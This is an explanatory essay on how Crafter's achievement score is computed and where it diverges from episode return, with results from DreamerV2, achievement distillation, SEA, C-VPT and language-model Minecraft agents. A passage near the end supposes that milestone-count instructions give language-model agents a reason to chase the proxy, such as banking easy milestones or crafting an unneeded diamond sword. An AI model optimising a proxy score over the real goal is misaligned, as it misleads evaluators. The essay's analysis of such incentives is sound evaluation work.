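The agent starts with the maximum of nine health points, so this total is always between −0.9 and 0. As Hafner points out, rounding the return up to a whole number gives the number of achievements. For example, a return of 11.1 means the agent unlocked twelve achievements and died.

The agent can't gain reward by getting hurt and recovering, just as it can't by going in a loop under potential-based shaping. With discounting, it loses slightly. At DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, recovering a health point 100 steps after losing it makes up for only 0.074 of the 0.1 reward lost.

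### How the score works

For each achievement, Hafner measures the success rate over all the episodes in an agent's first million steps of training. If sᵢ is the success rate of achievement i in percent, the score is

S = exp[(ln(1 + s₁) + ln(1 + s₂) + … + ln(1 + s₂₂)) ÷ 22] − 1

The logarithm makes a given increase count for more when the success rate is low. The table shows some invented examples.

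| Success rates | Achievements per episode | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven at 100%, eleven at 0% | 11 | 9.0 |
| All 22 at 20% | 4.4 | 20 |
| Eighteen at 90%, four at 0% | 16.2 | 39.1 |
| Eighteen at 90%, four at 1% | 16.24 | 44.5 |
| Everything at 100% except diamonds, at 0% | 21 | 80.9 |
| Everything at 100% except diamonds, at 1% | 21.01 | 83.5 |
| Everything at 100% except diamonds, at 35% | 21.35 | 95.4 |
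| All 22 at 100% | 22 | 100 |

In the first row, half of the logarithms are ln(101) and half are zero, so the score is √101 − 1, or about 9.0. The agent in the second row unlocks fewer than half as many achievements per episode but scores more than twice as high, because it sometimes unlocks each of them.

Hafner chose this formula because an agent can raise its reward through easy tasks alone. He argues that collecting a diamond in 1% of episodes instead of none is a meaningful improvement, while collecting wood in 95% instead of 90% is not. Yet the extra wood raises the average reward by 0.05 points per episode, and the diamonds raise it by only 0.01. In the score, the diamonds count about 13 times as much as the extra wood. Raising diamonds from 0% to 1% increases the score slightly more than raising another achievement from 50% to 100%.

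Another advantage is that nobody has to decide in advance which achievements are hard. MineRL's designers had to choose a value for each item, but Crafter's formula gives more weight to whatever the agent rarely does.

The score is close to a geometric mean, which would be zero for any agent that never found a diamond. Adding 1 to each success rate avoids this, but it also makes the ranking depend on the units. If the success rates were fractions instead of percentages, the first agent in the table would score 0.41 and the second 0.20, which reverses their order. The score's preference for breadth therefore comes partly from the use of percentages, which is unrelated to the game.

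### What the score leaves out

The score is meant to represent an agent's range of abilities. The next table gives some of Hafner's results for a random agent, three reward-trained agents and five human experts, who played 100 episodes in total. DreamerV2 is the predecessor of DreamerV3.

| Achievement | Random | Rainbow | PPO | DreamerV2 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake up | 93.6% | 93.3% | 92.5% | 92.8% | 73% |
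| Place a plant | 44.6% | 94.2% | 65.0% | 84.4% | 24% |
| Collect wood | 24.4% | 74.9% | 83.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Defeat a zombie | 0.1% | 39.6% | 2.0% | 53.1% | 84% |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 0.3% | 4.8% | 21.1% | 59.6% | 100% |
| Collect stone | 0% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 42.7% | 100% |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 78% |
| Collect iron | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Collect a diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
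| Eat a plant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 8% |
| **Score** | 1.6 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 50.5 |
| **Return** | 2.1 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 9.0 | 14.3 |

Some achievements require almost no ability. The random agent wakes up and places plants more often than the human experts do. Without credit for waking up, its score would fall from 1.6 to about 1.1. Collecting a sapling and planting it also take nearly the same skill, but they count as two achievements. These problems matter less for strong agents, because nearly all of them unlock the easy achievements and they differ mainly on the harder ones.

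A single lucky diamond barely raises the score, although a more common worry is that the score rewards luck. An agent that finds one diamond in 1,000 episodes has a success rate of 0.1%, which raises a score of 10 to only 10.05. Ten diamonds would raise it to about 10.35. That seems reasonable for a test of exploration, since an agent that has found ten diamonds has something to learn from. It is less reasonable for someone who wants an agent that can fetch a diamond, because this one fails 99% of the time.

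The score also doesn't reward combining skills in one episode. Suppose one agent unlocks all 22 achievements in half of its episodes and none in the rest, while another unlocks eleven in every episode but varies which ones, so that each achievement has a 50% success rate. Both agents score 50 and average eleven achievements per episode, but only the first ever unlocks all 22 in a single episode.

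The tech tree rules out the most extreme cases, because an agent can't collect a diamond without making an iron pickaxe in the same episode. But it doesn't connect every skill. The human experts unlocked all 22 achievements in five of their 100 episodes, which readers can't calculate from the success rates. Reporting the share of complete episodes alongside the score would provide that information.

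Measuring success during training has larger effects. An agent that learns from scratch can't score 100, however good it becomes, because its early failures count. DreamerV2's success rates over all of training add up to 7.8 achievements per episode, but its average return over the last 100,000 steps was 9.0.

Early failures can count for more than later successes, because the success rate is a share of episodes and better agents usually live longer. Suppose an agent trains for one million steps, and its episodes last 200 steps in the first half of training and 1,000 in the second. It plays 2,500 early episodes and 500 later ones. If it unlocks an achievement in every later episode but no early one, its success rate is only 17%.

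Hafner wanted the score to cover all of training partly so that it would also suit agents that explore without rewards. Such an agent may learn a task and later stop doing it, and the score still counts the earlier successes. Averaging over training also rewards fast learning, which is useful when practice is limited. But it makes the human score of 50.5 a poor target, because the experts had the instructions and several hours of practice before recording began.

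The achievements also leave out some abilities. When Hafner trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps, the agent learned to dig shelters and close them with stones at night, build bridges and tunnels, and defend plantations of saplings. None of these has its own achievement, so they raise the score only if they help the agent survive long enough to unlock one.

### When score and return disagree

In Hafner's results, PPO has a slightly higher score than Rainbow (4.6 against 4.3) but a lower return, so the choice of measure changes which agent ranks higher. PPO was better at making wooden pickaxes and collecting stone, while Rainbow was better at planting saplings and defeating zombies.

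The score and the return can disagree partly because Hafner measures the score over all of training and the return only at the end. This timing difference can't explain the disagreement between PPO and Rainbow, because even over all of training, Rainbow's success rates add up to more achievements per episode, 5.2 against PPO's 4.6.

Timing matters more for RND, an agent that seeks out unfamiliar images and receives no reward from the game. It scores 2.0 to the random agent's 1.6, but its return at the end of training was only 0.7, compared with 2.1 for the random agent. The gap is much narrower over the whole of training, when RND averaged 1.9 achievements per episode and the random agent 2.3, so RND had evidently stopped doing some of the things it had done earlier.

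The results of Moon, Yeom and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, show a larger disagreement. They trained PPO's network to predict which achievement the agent would unlock next, a method they call achievement distillation. The table compares the resulting agent with others after a million steps. MuZero + SPR, which plans by searching ahead, had also learned from 150 million steps of exploration data beforehand.

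| Agent | Score | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement distillation | 21.8 | 12.6 |
| MuZero + SPR | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| PPO, with an improved network | 15.6 | 10.3 |
| DreamerV3 | 14.8 | 10.9 |

Achievement distillation and MuZero + SPR have almost the same return, but their scores differ by more than five points. The order of PPO and DreamerV3 depends on whether they are ranked by score or by return. Their difference in score is small compared with the variation between runs, but their difference in return is slightly larger than that variation.

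Rare achievements explain part of the high score. The agent collected iron in just over 3% of episodes, about 20 times as often as DreamerV3. That difference adds only 0.03 points to the return but about 1.3 points to the score. Moon and colleagues also report that their method unlocked all 22 achievements. Each one did happen at least once, but the agent made iron tools in only about 0.01% of episodes and found diamonds only in individual runs. Such rare events add almost nothing to the score, so the score gives a fairer picture here than the claim of unlocking all 22.

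The same comparison shows how much an algorithm's details can affect its score. PPO scored 4.6 in Hafner's experiments and 8.2 in Moon and colleagues'. When Moon and colleagues made the network larger and changed how it normalises its inputs and targets, the score rose to 15.6. A new method may therefore beat an old PPO result because of better engineering.

Hafner expects methods that do well on Crafter to have a good chance in other environments. There is some evidence for this. Achievement distillation also raised PPO's results from 29.6 to 71.0 in Heist, a game where the agent must find keys in order, and from 3.3 to 8.0 in a grid world with keys and doors. But the ranking doesn't always carry over. PPO and DreamerV3 have similar scores in Crafter, while DreamerV3 did far better in Minecraft, although the Minecraft comparison used a different version of PPO.

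### Easy and hard achievements

A simple alternative to the score is to report easy and hard achievements separately. *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward* (Zhou and Garg, 2023) does this for an agent called SEA. SEA infers from recorded episodes which achievements depend on which, then practises them in that order and explores from the last known ones.

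IMPALA was trained first, and an achievement counted as easy if IMPALA unlocked it in more than 1% of episodes. That gave 17 easy achievements and four hard ones: making an iron pickaxe, making an iron sword, defeating a zombie and collecting a diamond.

| Agent | Easy achievements, average | Hard achievements, average | Diamond | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 93.9% | 0% | 0% | 38.5 |
| IMPALA with RND | 93.2% | 0.15% | 0% | 39.2 |
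| SEA | 92.5% | 49.3% | 4.2% | 75.5 |

The split clearly shows that SEA can do things IMPALA can't. SEA averages only about 11% more achievements per episode, 17.7 against 16.0. The score also shows a clear difference, but not which achievements account for it. From IMPALA's score of 38.5 alone, a reader couldn't tell whether it was fairly good at everything or excellent at most things and very poor at the rest.

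The average for the hard group conceals SEA's low diamond rate, which is far below its rates for the other three achievements (64% on average). Which achievements count as hard also depends on the algorithm used to draw the boundary and on the rules of the game. Zhou and Garg changed combat so that an agent needs a strong enough weapon to hurt a creature, which is why defeating a zombie counts as hard. In the original game, DreamerV2 defeated a zombie in 53% of episodes.

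They changed other rules too. The agent couldn't lose health, and an episode ended if the agent went 100 steps without a new achievement. SEA also used 500 million steps in total, including those for collecting its recordings. When Moon and colleagues tested it with the standard one million steps, it scored 1.2, less than an agent acting at random. A Crafter score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rules and the number of training steps.

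### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the score, but they don't always follow Hafner's rules. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) measures it after a million steps, while *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) compares agents after ten million frames. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) instead reports the average return over 100 separate test episodes.

Much of the recent progress comes from Craftax-Classic, a faster version of the game that has the same 22 achievements and makes training for billions of steps practical. In *CrafterDojo*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) trained expert agents in it for ten billion steps each, then trained another agent, C-VPT, to imitate 18,000 of the experts' episodes. The table gives their results and some earlier ones they cite, with returns as a percentage of the maximum of 22.

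| Agent | What it sees | Score | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Images | 14.5 | 53.2% |
| Dedieu and colleagues' agent (2025) | Images | 31.8 | 69.7% |
| Human experts | Images | 50.5 | 65.0% |
| Park and colleagues' experts | Exact game state | 97.3 | 96.1% |
| C-VPT | Images | 97.7 | 95.5% |

Dedieu and colleagues' agent has a higher return than the human experts but a much lower score, as we would expect if it unlocks most achievements reliably and a few hardly ever. For example, an agent that always unlocked the same fifteen would have a return of 68% and a score of only 22. The humans were less consistent, but they unlocked even their rarest achievement 8% of the time.

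C-VPT's score implies that it collects a diamond in at least about 60% of its episodes, because a lower success rate on any achievement would put the score under 97.7 even with all the others at 100%. The score comes from 100 episodes played after training, so it doesn't include early failures and isn't comparable with a score of 15 or 20 from the original test. Crafter is nearly solved, though, if judged by what an agent can do after training.

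Diamonds can still be difficult for an agent with as much practice. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes a PPO agent that unlocks almost every achievement in each episode but struggles to collect diamonds and eat plants. After ten billion steps, it collected a diamond in 35% of 10,000 test episodes. As the earlier examples show, an agent with that diamond rate could still score as high as 95.4.

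Survival may explain part of the difference, since longer episodes leave more time to search. This agent's median episode lasted 632 steps, whereas episodes by Park and colleagues' experts averaged 7,887. The score doesn't distinguish between a diamond after 500 steps and one after 9,000.

In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) report achievement depth as well as the score and return. Depth is how far along the tech tree an achievement is, from 1 for the first steps to 8 for a diamond. They found that an early version of their agent, which followed goals set by code written by a language model, had competitive success rates on key achievements but didn't quickly unlock deeper ones such as the diamond.

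Depth is useful for studying the path to a diamond because it excludes easy achievements that don't lead there. But depth isn't the same as difficulty. Eating a plant is only third in its chain, after collecting and placing a sapling, yet the human experts managed it less often than they found diamonds. The agent has to protect the plant for hundreds of steps while it grows.

The full version of Craftax adds deeper levels with new dangers and materials, and leaves much more room for improvement. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) reports that, as far as its developers knew, trained agents had reached only the first four levels. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026), an agent trained for a billion steps collected wood in almost every attempt and stone in 96%, but sapphires and rubies each in only 1%.

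### Milestone counts for language-model agents

Language-model agents can play Minecraft without training on item rewards, but researchers still use milestones to measure their progress. Su, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 12,000 steps to find a diamond from scratch in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*. Their ten milestones were MineRL's items without planks and sticks.

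The experiment compared ways of remembering earlier events. PRO-LONG keeps a searchable text log, and VISTA lets the agent look again at earlier images. Su and colleagues' own system, MFM, combines searchable records with images and the agent's notes. The table shows the average number of milestones over three runs.

| Model | No lasting memory | PRO-LONG | VISTA | MFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
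| Claude Opus 5 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.3 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 10.0 |

Near the top of the scale, a small difference in the average milestone count can correspond to a large difference in the number of diamonds. Given the reported spread between runs, an average of 9.3 means one run with ten milestones and two with nine, and an average of 9.7 means two with ten and one with nine. The missing milestone was probably the diamond, because it comes last. If so, GPT-6 Astra found diamonds in one of three runs with PRO-LONG, two with VISTA and all three with MFM, so its diamond rate tripled from PRO-LONG to MFM while its average milestone count rose by only 7%.

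Three runs are too few to measure that rate well. An agent that finds a diamond half the time would succeed in all three runs one time in eight. Su and colleagues used only three because long runs with these models are expensive. On a longer task, a single run with Claude Opus 5 cost between $108 and $969. With so few runs, a milestone count is more informative than a success rate because it also measures how far the agent got in failed runs.

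The longer task has 24 milestones and ends with killing the Ender Dragon, Minecraft's final boss. Its instructions tell the agent that its score is the number of milestones it reaches, in any order, and that it should "bank whichever are already within reach" before pursuing the next one on the list. This gives the agent a reason to pursue the proxy even though nobody trained it to.

This advice is harmless for a furnace, which the agent needs anyway. It could be less helpful for the diamond sword, which is on the list but uses up two diamonds and isn't required to reach the dragon. Breaking diamond ore and picking up the diamond are separate milestones, so finding one diamond can earn two. The best agent averaged 16 of the 24 milestones, but no agent killed the dragon or even the first of the monsters on the way to it.

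*CODE-SHARP* avoids this incentive in its Craftax tests by requiring the agent to complete milestones in order, so the agent gets no credit for easy items further down the list. But a fixed order can penalise a sensible alternative, such as building a furnace before looking for iron.

Park and colleagues instead report a separate success rate for each of three final items in Craftax-Classic. The agent starts with nothing and has 300 steps to make an iron pickaxe or an iron sword, or 500 to find a diamond. A language model that chose every action itself failed at all three tasks. When a language model planned the steps and a trained agent related to C-VPT carried them out, the success rates were 22% for the pickaxe, 41% for the sword and 7% for the diamond. A hand-written planner raised the pickaxe rate to 44%, but its diamond rate was also 7%.
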